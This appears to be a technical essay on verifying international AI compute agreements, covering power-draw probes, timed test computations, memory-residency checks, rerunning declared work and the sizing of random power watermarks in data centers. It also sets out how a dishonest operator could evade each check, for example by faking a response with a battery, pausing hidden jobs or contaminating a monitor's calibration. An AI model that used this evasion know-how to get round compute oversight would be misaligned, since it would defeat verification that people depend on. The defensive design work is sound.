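Other smoothing equipment works over different timescales. According to *EasyRider*, the capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 racks cover changes of up to about 60 milliseconds. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) gives a range of milliseconds to seconds for capacitor shelves in general, and minutes for site-wide batteries. Ordinary backup batteries also last for minutes, but they are less of a concern because, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), their makers don't intend them for repeated smoothing.

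An operator with a controllable battery can also use it to fake a response. In the example with 50 accelerators, the operator could charge the battery at 15 kW during the full-load test, and the site meter would show the same rise that the telemetry reports. Faking a ten-second test this way takes about 0.04 kWh, less than many laptop batteries hold. Hiding the training's extra 15 kW for a day would take 360 kWh, which the operator would eventually have to draw from the grid. So a battery can fake the response to a short probe with little energy, but it can't hide a long run from a meter that adds up energy over weeks, as long as the verifier knows the site's other loads well enough.

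Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate an energy store large enough to flatten the load. They suggest putting the meter, or a second one, between the store and the accelerators, where the power still varies. A meter on the store can also detect smoothed swings, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with them. If the store is inside the rack, the meter has to go inside too, closer to the chips. A probe on an accelerator's own power cable, like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used, is downstream of any rack or site battery.

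Moving the meter doesn't help if the accelerator itself smooths its power draw. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes "gap filling", in which the GPUs do meaningless work during pauses to keep their power up. A user turns it on with a single software setting. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar "power burner" mode in NVIDIA's firmware. If the verifier asks for a pause while either is running, the power may hardly fall in any reading, from the on-board counter to the site meter, because the board is still drawing that power.

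Newer GPUs can also limit how fast their power rises, hold it above a minimum, and keep it up for a while after the work stops. An honest operator with these features on could fail a test because the response starts late or lasts too long. The verifier should ask for the settings in advance and measure a genuine response with them on. If the GPUs keep their power up when work pauses, a probe that adds work is better than one that pauses it, provided that the GPUs have room below their power limit.

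### Choosing the readings

A verifier that can install its own equipment should probe power, reading it from both the accelerators' own counters and a meter on the feed to each server or rack, placed between any battery and the accelerators. The counters measure each accelerator, and the meter is a check on their sum. Each change in load should last several seconds so that NVML's one-second average has time to follow it. A meter on each accelerator's cable would be a stronger check, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably need continuous on-site monitoring.

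If the operator allows a meter only on the site's feed, the verifier should probe many accelerators at once and ask for a second meter on any large battery. If the verifier can't install any meter and the chips don't protect their counters, I would count only the results of the test calculations as evidence, because the verifier would have to trust the operator for the telemetry between tests.

The other counters are weaker targets. Utilization, memory use and clock speed are hard to check against anything measured outside the accelerator, so a probe that changes them can catch only a careless forger. But including them takes almost no extra effort and makes forgery a little harder. For example, when the load jumps, power rises at once but temperature climbs more slowly, and a forger who edits only the power column will leave the temperature flat.

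## Issuing test computations to accelerators

A test computation asks an accelerator for a result that takes fresh work to produce, and the verifier times the reply. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built four such tests for a verifier who trusts neither the server nor the accelerator inside it. A typical round has these steps:

1. The verifier draws a random value, which serves as the nonce, combines it with the current time to make a challenge, and starts a clock.
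2. The accelerator solves the challenge and returns a hash of its solutions, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any of them changes.
3. The verifier stops the clock, subtracts an allowance for network delay and checks the answer.
4. After many rounds, the verifier averages the times. The accelerator passes if the average is at most 1/λ seconds, where λ is the number of rounds per second that the verifier demands.

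A hidden job that shares the accelerator raises the average round time. But the published procedure averages only the rounds with correct answers, so an operator could exclude slow rounds by sending wrong answers. A verifier should treat wrong and missing answers as failures.

Three of the tests occupy the processor and run round after round. The fourth occupies the memory and comes at random times.

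### Hash puzzles and delay functions

In a hash puzzle, the accelerator has to find an input x whose hash H(x) falls below a target. No known method beats trying inputs one after another. If a fraction p of inputs succeed, the search takes 1/p attempts on average, and the verifier can check the result with a single hash. Monfared and colleagues used Argon2, a hash that needs a lot of memory, to make the puzzle harder to offload to other kinds of processor.

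Attempts are independent, so solve times follow an exponential distribution. The 1,000 solutions that Monfared and colleagues timed on an NVIDIA T4, a small older accelerator, fit this pattern. The standard deviation of the times therefore equals their mean, so one slow answer is weak evidence of a hidden job. If a hidden job takes half the accelerator's capacity, the average solve time doubles, and the verifier needs about 33 solutions, with a limit 45% above the honest average, for a 1% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate. If the hidden job takes only a tenth of the capacity, the verifier needs about 1,400 solutions for the same error rates.

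A language model with 1.1 billion parameters, running on the same T4 and using about 2 GB of memory, delayed the puzzle answers moderately. One with 7 billion parameters, using about 9 GB, delayed them more.

A sequential delay function has much steadier timing. The accelerator starts from a number x and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

y = x^(2^T) mod N

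Each squaring depends on the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up a chain. The accelerator also returns a proof that lets the verifier check y without repeating all the squarings. Since one chain would leave most of the accelerator idle, Monfared and colleagues ran 256 at once. Solve time grew almost in proportion to T and varied far less than with the hash puzzles, so a verifier would need fewer rounds.

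This test is weak because squaring large numbers runs on the chip's general-purpose cores, while AI models do over 90% of their arithmetic as matrix multiplications, mostly on separate units called tensor cores. The language models disturbed the delay function by different amounts, depending on how much each used the general-purpose cores. A hidden job that stays mostly on the tensor cores would probably disturb it less.

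### Checking a matrix product

The third test uses the tensor cores directly. The accelerator multiplies two random matrices A and B, each with 32,768 rows and columns, and returns the product C. This takes about 70 trillion operations, or a quarter of a second at the published peak speed of an A100. Repeating the multiplication would be slow for a verifier without an accelerator, so Monfared and colleagues check it with Freivalds' 1977 method.

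The verifier draws a random list r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and compares the two. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list of numbers, which require much less computation than multiplying two matrices. If C is correct, the results agree. If C is wrong, the difference C − AB has at least one nonzero entry, in some column j. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of the two possible values of entry j can make the results agree, so a wrong answer passes with a probability of at most 1/2.

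Monfared and colleagues use five rounds, each with a new r, so a wrong answer passes with a probability of at most 1/32, or about 3%. The five rounds take roughly 1/2,000 as much computation as the multiplication.

The bound is much too pessimistic for an operator who simply skips work. If he fills ten columns with guesses instead of computing them, the errors normally go undetected only if r is zero in all ten places in every round. The chance of that is 2^−50, and skipping the columns saves him 0.03% of the work.

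The 1/32 chance that Freivalds' check accepts a wrong product matters if the multiplication is itself a puzzle. Monfared and colleagues' version has exponentially distributed solve times, like the hash puzzle. If a product wins when its hash falls below a target, an operator can compute one product honestly and then alter a single entry repeatedly, getting a new hash each time for almost no work. Twenty rounds of the check would cut the chance of accepting such a product to one in a million and still take only about 1/500 of the computation of the multiplication.

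Rounding makes this forgery easier. Accelerators add up many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition affects the last digits of the sum, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences between A(Br) and Cr. An alteration smaller than the tolerance always passes. The verifier can avoid rounding by filling the matrices with whole numbers between −22 and 22, because every sum then stays small enough for the hardware to hold exactly. However, such small numbers fit in an 8-bit format, in which an A100's peak speed is twice as high. The verifier must then base the deadline on the faster format, or the operator could finish early and use the rest of the time for a hidden job.

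The verifier must keep r secret until the accelerator's answer is fixed, because anyone who knows r can compute A(Br) without multiplying the two matrices. The product C also takes 4.3 GB, which needs over three seconds to cross a 10-gigabit link, far longer than the computation. The accelerator should therefore first send a hash of C, which fixes the answer and stops the clock, and then send C itself.

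Language models that used an H100's tensor cores more heavily slowed this test more. Of the three processor tests, it is closest to the work a verifier would want to detect.

### Data that must stay on the chip

The memory-residency test checks whether the accelerator still holds a block of data that the verifier gave it. In the main experiment, the block was 60 GB of random data on an H100, which has 80 GB of memory. The verifier waits for a uniformly random time between 0 and 120 seconds, then sends a fresh nonce. The accelerator hashes the nonce together with the block, using a version of Argon2 in which each result determines where to read next. The accelerator can't prepare the answer in advance, and it can't compress the random data to save space.

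An operator who needs the space for a hidden job could move the block to the server's ordinary memory. The accelerator then has to read it over PCIe, the link between the two, which adds roughly

extra time ≈ data read / speed of the link

In 550 measurements, response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds between answers from the chip's own memory and answers from the server's memory, and the two groups were easy to tell apart. They remained distinct when the challenges came over a network.

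At PCIe's peak rate of about 64 GB per second, reading all 60 GB would add nearly a second, so a gap of 350 milliseconds suggests that a challenge reads only about a third of the block. If the reads are spread evenly, moving a tenth of the block adds only about 35 milliseconds, which the verifier may not be able to distinguish from normal variation in response times.

An operator could also keep the block in the memory of a neighbouring accelerator. NVIDIA's direct links between accelerators are several times faster than PCIe, so the gap might shrink to around 50 milliseconds. Monfared and colleagues measured only the server's memory. The verifier can prevent this by giving every accelerator its own block and challenging them all at once, so that no neighbour has spare memory.

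Monfared and colleagues see no practical advantage in other ways of drawing the waiting time, but a uniform draw lets the operator move the data more safely just after a challenge, when the chance of another one within 12 seconds is 10%. With exponentially distributed waits of the same average length, the chance would be 18% in any 12 seconds, so no moment would be safer than another.

Several language models ran next to the 60 GB block without displacing it. A model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the block into the server's memory, which visibly delayed the answer. The test therefore limits a hidden job to the remaining 20 GB, but doesn't detect a job that fits. Training can be divided among many accelerators, so a limit of 20 GB each would slow a large run but wouldn't necessarily stop it.

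### Costs and missing error rates

Monfared and colleagues compared the tests' overhead over ten minutes while language models ran. The three processor tests ran continuously, drew noticeably more power and took up working memory. The hash puzzles and the delay function also noticeably reduced the number of words the models produced per second. The memory test barely affected power or speed, but it takes up three quarters of an H100's memory for as long as monitoring lasts, so an honest operator whose model needs more than 20 GB would have to spread the model over more accelerators.

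A more basic problem for the processor tests is that the operator sees each request and can pause a hidden job until it has answered. If the verifier runs a ten-second test every ten minutes to save power, the hidden job loses less than 2% of its time. Continuous testing prevents this but also takes capacity from honest work. Pausing doesn't help against the memory test, because the operator also has to move 60 GB back onto the chip, which takes about as long as the delay the verifier is looking for.

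The experiments showed that the distributions of answer times shift, but Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds for particular hardware and measured no false-alarm or miss rates. They leave the full protocol to later work, including how to protect the operator's secrets and deal with operators who adapt to the tests. The only jobs they ran beside the tests were ordinary language models answering requests, so they did not measure how strongly a training run would disturb the tests.

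### Timing the code itself

An older method sets a much tighter deadline. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) sends the accelerator a program that computes a checksum over its own instructions, starting from the verifier's random challenge. The program fills every processor and register on an A100, so any extra instruction either changes the checksum or slows the computation. A correct checksum that arrives in time shows that the accelerator is running exactly this program.

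The program took 0.4941 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. An honest accelerator that misses the deadline repeats the test. When they added one no-op instruction to a loop of 428 instructions, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest run, at 0.4966 seconds, missed the deadline. Monfared and colleagues report nothing comparable for their tests.

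However, this version leaves out the defence against an attacker who runs an altered copy of the program while computing the checksum from an untouched original. To stop this attack, the program has to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. The accelerator then spends time waiting for the new instructions and reaches only 75% of its peak speed, and the attacker could use the idle quarter. In another version, Ivanov and colleagues fill that quarter with extra calculations, but the verifier then needs more than eight minutes on a fast server to check a 12-second run.

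SAGE also requires more trust than the tests above. The verifier runs on the same machine as the accelerator, in a protected area of the processor, and relies on NVIDIA's driver, which a data-center operator who owns the server could replace. In return, a successful test lets the verifier set up a secret key with the accelerator and run a program of its choice there. This protects the program and its data, but not the power readings, which still reach the verifier through the server's software.

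### Rerunning declared work

A verifier can also check work that the operator says it has already done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center records what each chip did. The verifier checks the records, partly by rerunning some of the jobs, and the data center then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

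If 1% of the registered jobs are false, rerunning 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The operator has to commit to the results before learning which jobs the verifier will pick, for the same reason that r has to stay secret in Freivalds' method. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices on the cables between a data center and the outside world that hash all the traffic as it passes. The verifier can later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility replay the work. The operator can't invent a record afterwards, because it would have to match a hash that the verifier already holds.

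Rounding is a problem here too, because an honest rerun on different hardware gives slightly different numbers, and a dishonest operator can blame any mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes this excuse with software that runs on an ordinary processor and exactly reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA accelerators, including the A100 and H100, so any mismatch fails the check.

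As an optional part of their method, Monfared and colleagues propose identifying an accelerator's model from its characteristic rounding errors on a fixed calculation and mixing that fingerprint into the memory test. But if software can reproduce the errors, another device can produce the fingerprint. Even without such software, an operator can measure the fingerprint once and store it, because the input never changes. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that the fingerprint isn't a secure binding.

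Unlike a live test, rerunning can show that a declared job is genuine without using the operator's accelerators. It can't reveal an undeclared job, which never appears in the register, so the verifier has to infer that job from capacity that the declared work leaves unexplained. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* estimates how much rerunning reduces the hidden work that could go undetected. With only a power meter and an A100's measured efficiency range, the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared number format over the whole period. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. It falls to 0.059 when the verifier can rerun the declared work under known operating conditions and the other restrictions in the paper's strictest case hold.

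Rerunning a company's or government's jobs exposes its models and data, so doing so requires a facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. A test computation with random inputs, by contrast, reveals nothing about the operator's work.

### Which accelerator answered

A correct, timely answer shows that some hardware did the work after the verifier drew the nonce, but that hardware may be in another building. The deadline exposes a relayed challenge only if the relay adds more delay than the margin allows.

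Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. SAGE's deadline leaves 2.3 milliseconds of slack, which is enough for a round trip to an accelerator 230 km away. A memory test with its deadline halfway into the 350-millisecond gap leaves 175 milliseconds, and a round trip to an accelerator 10,000 km away takes only 100. The remote accelerator would need its own copy of the block, but an operator with spare hardware could easily arrange that.

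Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, try to identify individual chips by measuring how long each of an accelerator's processors takes to read from different parts of memory. On one card at full load, this map of read times stayed almost unchanged for six hours, with a typical variation of 0.09 clock cycles. The maps of two cards differed enough to tell which card each processor's measurements came from. But the two cards were different models, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier studies for the claim that cards of the same model also differ.

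They argue that such a map exposes a relayed challenge, because the remote accelerator has a different one. That works if the verifier controls the measuring program. If the operator controls the server, he could record the right accelerator's map and send it with the remote accelerator's answer. The hashes that seal the map show that nobody changed it later, but not when it was measured.

Alpay and Alpay also note that an operator with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the program. The agreement must therefore define in advance what a refusal means.

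### Joining the answer to the power reading

An answer from the right accelerator does not show that the telemetry is genuine, because the operator can still replay old readings. To link the answer to the telemetry, the verifier has to choose a test that changes the accelerator's power draw and check that the power reading changes at the same times.

The matrix test suits this best because it keeps the tensor cores busy. One multiplication is too short for a reading averaged over a second, so the verifier should ask for a chain of them. Each pair of matrices should be generated from the hash of the previous product, so that the operator can't divide the chain among several accelerators. Twenty multiplications would take about five seconds on an A100. The memory test hardly changes the power, but the verifier can instead check the reported memory use, which should never fall below 60 GB.

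A single rise in power is easy to miss among other changes, so the verifier should alternate work and pauses in a random pattern. Engineers already use alternating loads to calibrate power monitoring. The test program in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) switches accelerators between idle and full power for user-chosen durations and starts each busy period on all of them at once. A verifier would only have to draw the durations at random and require the matrix products as proof of the work.

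The amount of work also predicts the energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation in the 16-bit format, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. A multiplication of the size above would use between 77 and 154 joules. Because the verifier chooses the matrices, it can narrow this range by measuring the energy of the same multiplication on a trusted accelerator beforehand.

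The table shows what the verifier would see if the suspect accelerators had been declared idle and any hidden job on them ran near full power. The meter belongs to the verifier and covers only those accelerators.

| What the operator does | Answer | Reported power | Verifier's meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the test on idle accelerators and reports honestly | On time | Rises | Rises |
| Pauses a hidden job and sends an unedited recording | On time | Doesn't change | Barely changes |
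| Keeps a hidden job running and edits the recording | Late | Rises | Barely changes |
| Pauses a hidden job and edits the recording | On time | Rises | Barely changes |
| Sends the test to other accelerators and edits the recording | On time, if they are close enough | Rises | Barely changes |

Without the meter, the verifier catches only an operator who forgets to edit the recording or doesn't pause the job. The last two rows look the same as honest behaviour until the verifier compares the reported rise with its own meter. The comparison matters more than the rise itself, because neither reading should change much on accelerators already near full power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues more generally that an adversary may find it hard to keep complex claims consistent across several sources of data, even when the verifier can't authenticate each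 one.

A verifier can also issue known computations to check whether its own monitor works. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and trained a detector only on recordings of declared work (generating text, reading prompts and idling). The detector flags anything that looks different from these recordings. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among stretches of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

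The monitor failed silently when it was built from the wrong recordings. In one trial, Kimpson left idling out of the recordings that the detector learned from but included it in those that set the alarm threshold. The threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also never sounded on declared work, so the verifier would have seen nothing unusual. Running known training exposed the fault, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of it while the working monitor flagged all of it.

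A matrix multiplication test could serve the same purpose, since Kimpson's working monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that included large matrix multiplications. If the monitor raises no alarm during a test of about ten seconds, either it is faulty or the accelerator behind the probe didn't run the test.

But an obvious test can miss a subtler fault. Kimpson included 18 five-second stretches of training in the 340 stretches used to set the threshold, as a cheating operator might during the recording. The monitor then missed every stretch of a training job that ran alongside inference, although it still flagged over 99.66% of training that ran alone. A verifier should therefore have someone watch the original recordings being made. It should also sometimes use a test that mixes training steps with the operator's declared inference, since a large matrix multiplication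 on an otherwise idle accelerator is much easier to detect.

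## Sizing a power probe for an AI cluster

How long a power test must run depends on the probe's size relative to the ordinary variation in the load. This example assumes a hall with about 10,000 accelerators that draws 10 MW. All the inputs are illustrative, and a verifier would have to replace them with measurements from the real site.

A verifier-owned meter on the hall's feed reports the average power once per second. Its readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 MW and vary independently from one second to the next. The verifier picks 200 accelerators and generates a secret random sequence of ons and offs, one for each second. The accelerators run a test calculation in each "on" second and idle in each "off" second. Each accelerator's power draw changes by 500 W between the two states, so together they move the hall's power 50 kW above and below a midpoint.

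A 500 W swing is a cautious figure for an H100. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a swing of 667 W at the grid for a chip that draws 700 W at full load and about 100 W at idle. With that swing, the test below would take 21 minutes instead of 37.

### The length of the test

Let s(k) be +1 in an on second and −1 in an off second, and let y(k) be the meter reading minus the average reading over the whole test. The verifier runs the correlation test, which here means averaging the products:

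c = (1/n) Σ s(k) y(k)

A random sequence rarely has exactly as many ons as offs. Unless the average reading is subtracted, the typical imbalance over 2,240 seconds would turn the hall's constant 10 MW into an error of about 210 kW, four times the signal.

If the accelerators follow the sequence, c averages 50 kW. If the readings are an old recording, or if the accelerators were busy with a hidden job throughout, c averages zero. In both cases it scatters with a standard deviation of 500/√n kW. The threshold has to lie z₁ standard deviations below 50 kW, so that an honest hall rarely fails, and z₂ standard deviations above zero, so that a missing response rarely passes. Both conditions hold when

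50 = (z₁ + z₂) × 500/√n

Writing d for the ratio of the signal to the scatter, here 50/500 = 0.1, this becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives z₁ = 3.09, and a miss rate of 5% gives z₂ = 1.645. So n is 22.4/0.01, or about 2,240 readings, which take 37 minutes. The threshold is about 17 kW. The test occupies 200 accelerators for that time, which uses about 125 accelerator-hours, or roughly 0.05% of the hall's daily capacity of 240,000.

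Doubling the number of accelerators doubles d, which cuts the time to a quarter. Twice as many accelerators for a quarter of the time is half as many accelerator-hours, so the larger probe is also the cheaper one:

| Accelerators | Total swing | Time | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 kW | 2.5 hours | 249 |
| 200 | 100 kW | 37 minutes | 125 |
| 400 | 200 kW | 9 minutes | 62 |
| 1,000 | 500 kW | 90 seconds | 25 |

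### How noisy the hall is

The test time also grows with the square of the background scatter, so the scatter is the input most worth measuring. With 1 MW of scatter instead of 0.5 MW, the 200-accelerator test takes 2.5 hours, and with 0.25 MW it takes 9 minutes.

If the power of 10,000 accelerators varied independently by 250 W each, their total would scatter by only 25 kW, and the probe would be detectable within six readings. A scatter of 0.5 MW would therefore require many accelerators to change their power together, as they do in a large training job.

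How much the load swings depends on the mix of jobs. Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rented Oscillations*, modelled a data center with the same average load under three mixes. With many training jobs running at different rhythms, the load swung by 12% of its average from peak to trough. With three jobs carrying 40% of the demand, it swung by 29%, and with a single job, by 58%. In a 10 MW hall, a 58% swing is 5.8 MW, which implies a standard deviation of up to 2.9 MW. If all of that variation appeared in the readings, the 200-accelerator test would take 21 hours.

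The single job repeated its cycle 1.2 times per second, so averaging readings over one second keeps only 16% of the swing and leaves a scatter of about 0.45 MW. But iterations can last up to ten seconds, and a one-second average does little to smooth such slow cycles. With a five-second iteration, the test would still take about 18 hours. The verifier could shorten it by filtering out the job's rhythm, which occupies a narrow band of frequencies, while the random sequence occupies a wide one. A hall that only answers users' requests should have a much steadier power draw, because independent requests average out.

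### Drifting loads and slow meters

Real loads also drift, so an above-average reading is usually followed by another. Even if 90% of each second's deviation carries over to the next, the test need not be longer if the verifier draws a new value every second, because the random signs in the sum cancel drift as well as they cancel independent noise.

The verifier can use the drift to shorten the test. It groups the seconds into pairs, randomly makes each pair on-then-off or off-then-on, and compares the two seconds within each pair. Most of the drift is the same in both seconds and cancels. With the 90% carry-over, the test then takes under 4 minutes instead of 37.

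This trick is harder to use with a slow meter. If the meter reports an average only every ten seconds and the sequence changes every second, the ons and offs mostly cancel inside each reading, and the test takes over six hours. The sequence should therefore hold each level for the full ten seconds. With independent noise, the test then takes 37 minutes again, because there are a tenth as many readings but each one is less noisy. With drift, the noise within a ten-second block does not average out well, and the test takes 4.5 hours. Pairing the blocks shortens the test to 2.2 hours.

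The meter's clock also has to agree with the sequence. If the readings run half a second late and the verifier doesn't correct for it, the correlation falls by half and the 37-minute test takes two and a half hours. If they run a full second late, an honest hall appears not to have responded. Longer blocks make the test less sensitive to timing errors.

### Batteries between the probe and the meter

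Smoothing equipment has a similar effect to a slow meter. With a rack battery like the prototype built by Jensen and colleagues, which passes only about a tenth of a change in the first second, the length of the test depends on how much of the signal's variance gets through. Suppose only the probed racks have such batteries, the rest of the load is independent from second to second, and the verifier knows how the batteries behave and looks for the smoothed response:

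| Each level lasts | Share of the signal's variance that passes | Time with 200 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5% | 13 hours |
| 10 seconds | 37% | 1.7 hours |
| 60 seconds | 83% | 45 minutes |

If every rack has a battery, the probe is easier to detect than the table suggests, because the batteries smooth both the background and the probe, leaving their ratio at each frequency unchanged. The probe gets harder to detect only once loads that no battery smooths, such as pumps and chillers, account for most of the scatter.

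Minute-long levels, however, are slow enough for drift to matter a great deal. With the 90% carry-over, the time in the last row rises from 45 minutes to 12 hours. A meter between the batteries and the accelerators avoids these problems.

### A single rack

A verifier might suspect one rack, or have permission to disturb only one. A 40 kW rack with 32 accelerators can vary its power draw by 16 kW, or 8 kW either side of the midpoint. This gives d = 0.016 at the hall's meter, so the test takes 24 hours and uses 780 accelerator-hours. That is more than six times as many accelerator-hours as the original test used, and the test covers only 0.3% of the hall.

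If the meter is on the rack itself and the rack's other load scatters by 2 kW (5% of the total, as in the hall), d is 4 and the formula gives only two readings. That is too few, because a recording would match two random values by chance a quarter of the time. With 20 random values, as in the neutron-source check, the chance is about one in a million, so 20 seconds is a sensible minimum for any probe, however strong.

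Testing every rack in the hall this way would use about 56 accelerator-hours, less than half of what the hall-level test uses for 200 accelerators, but it requires more than 300 power meters. The verifier is choosing between buying the meters once and using more computation in every test.

### Choosing the frequency band

The time for which each level lasts sets the frequencies at which the probe acts. Several things limit the choice:

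- Slow background drift hides a probe whose levels last for minutes.
- Batteries and slow meters remove a probe that changes every second.
- Kimpson and colleagues search for the rhythm of training between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, so a probe in that band competes with the strongest background.
- Power grids have natural oscillations of their own, which a load can excite. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline from the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, gives the range as 0.1 to 2 cycles per second.

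Holding each power level for about ten seconds fits between these limits. A random sequence that changes every second has about 80% of its variance above 0.1 cycles per second, mostly inside the grid's range. If each level lasts ten seconds, 90% of the variance is below 0.1 cycles per second, or about 86% if the levels are paired.

For the hall in this example, a reasonable design uses 400 accelerators and pairs of ten-second levels. If 90% of the background fluctuation carries over from each second to the next, the test takes about 32 minutes and 215 accelerator-hours, or 0.09% of a day's capacity. This is nearly twice the accelerator-hours of the idealised 200-accelerator test. The design works with meters that report only every ten seconds, provided their clock matches the sequence.

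### How large a probe the grid allows

By the formula alone, the best probe would use every accelerator in the hall, because that makes the test shortest and cheapest. The main reason to use fewer is that large loads that change in step can disturb the grid. In May 2026 NERC issued its "Level 3" alert on data centers and similar loads because, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it had observed sudden drops in load and significant oscillations that developed within seconds, too fast for grid operators to respond.

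Grid companies have started to limit how much a large load's power can vary. California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), a draft from the organisation that runs most of California's grid, lists several of these limits. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has proposed keeping variation below 10 MW over five seconds. Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, has a similar limit, and two other grid companies allow 25 MW. California ISO has not yet decided its own limit on these fast variations, but its draft would cap slower changes at 20 MW per minute, averaged over ten minutes.

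The 400-accelerator probe swings by 200 kW, or 2% of the strictest of these limits on short-term variation. All 10,000 accelerators together would swing by 5 MW, half the limit. But the limits apply to the whole site, which may hold many halls, and training may already use up the allowance. The resonance study above estimates that 100,000 H100s working in step would swing by 67 MW. A site like that has to smooth its load to meet a 10 MW limit, and a probe large enough to detect at the main meter might push the site's variation over the limit.

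Some small grids tolerate much smaller power swings than the Texas grid does. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) simulated a 1 MW local power system fed mostly by solar panels and similar sources, and found that synchronized changes in the power draw of 1,000 GPUs could make it unstable. Those changes were much faster than the ones proposed here, but a verifier should not assume that a probe that is harmless in Texas is also harmless on a small grid.

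A simple cap keeps the total swing no larger than the standard deviation of the hall's ordinary load. In the example, this allows 1,000 accelerators, which would raise the standard deviation of the readings from 0.5 to 0.56 MW. If several halls on one site run probes at once, each should have its own random sequence. Ten halls following the same sequence would move the site's load ten times as much as one hall, while ten independent sequences would typically move it about three times as much.

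The grid company also needs a say in when probes run. NERC's guideline suggests that grid operators could ask large loads to postpone any oscillating behaviour while the grid is poorly damped. A verifier should accept such a delay, but only if the grid company requests it directly. Otherwise the data-center operator could claim that a delay was needed whenever a test was inconvenient.

Cooling also limits the size of the probe. A 200 kW swing held for ten seconds adds or withholds 2 megajoules of heat, enough to warm half a tonne of water by about one degree, which a hall's cooling loop should absorb easily. If the whole hall took part, each change in level would involve enough heat to warm twelve tonnes of water by one degree. Fans and pumps would then respond to the probe after a delay, and their late power draw would partly cancel the signal.

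### What else it costs

At an illustrative $3 per accelerator-hour, one 32-minute test with 400 accelerators costs about $650. Testing weekly would cost $34,000 per year and testing daily $236,000, compared with about $260 million for a year of accelerator time across the whole hall. These figures exclude the most troublesome costs.

A training job can't continue without all of its accelerators because, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, each step waits for the slowest GPU. If the verifier takes 400 accelerators from a job that uses 4,000, the other 3,600 stop as well, and the test takes up 2,150 accelerator-hours instead of 215. Saving and restarting the job adds to that total. Serving users is easier to interrupt because the operator can send requests to the other 96% of the hall, though answers might slow down at busy times.

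**Scheduling.** The verifier should pick whole jobs at random from the operator's list, add some accelerators that the operator has declared idle, and probe all of them. Probing whole jobs avoids leaving the rest of a job waiting for the part being probed. Letting the operator choose free accelerators would cost less, but the operator could then always offer ones without a hidden job. The agreement should state how much notice the operator gets, which has to be long enough to save a job but too short to move one elsewhere.

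The verifier can run the probe remotely, but inspectors have to install the meter and check that no cable bypasses it. If two inspectors spend two days at the hall every quarter, at an illustrative $1,500 per person per day, they cost $24,000 per year before travel. This is a little less than the cost of the weekly tests.

One meter on the hall's feed is enough for the main design, and it only needs to be fast enough to resolve ten-second levels. The verifier may be able to use equipment that the grid needs anyway. NERC's May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, asks grid companies to install recorders at data centers, and the Californian draft would require fast meters that send their readings to the grid company in real time. A grid company has less reason than the operator to falsify the readings. However,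 the alert creates no legal obligation, and NERC's proposed registration of such loads starts at 20 MW, so a 10 MW hall with its own connection would fall outside it. On a larger site, the grid's meter would measure all the halls together.

A power meter can leak commercial information because it records more than the response to the probe. It can show the length of a training iteration, which depends on the size of the model, the hardware and how the operator has divided the work, and a competitor would like to know all three. A meter on each accelerator's cable can reveal more. When Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of a GPU writing text, it flagged every stretch in which the GPU was reading prompts, so current alone can show which of the two a customer's system is doing.

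The correlation test makes it possible to limit the leak because it needs each reading only once. A sealed device at the meter could hold the secret sequence, delete each reading after adding it to a few running totals, and report c and the scatter at the end. The operator would have to trust that the device deletes the readings, and the verifier would have to trust that the operator hasn't altered the device, so both would want to inspect it before it is sealed. The verifier would also be unable to check the raw data when a result is unclear.

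### No trial yet

There appears to be no published trial of a random watermark in a data center's power, so this design is untested. The studies that use data-center power to check on operators only measure the load, without adding a signal to it. Kimpson and colleagues plan to study real training on many GPUs with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment.

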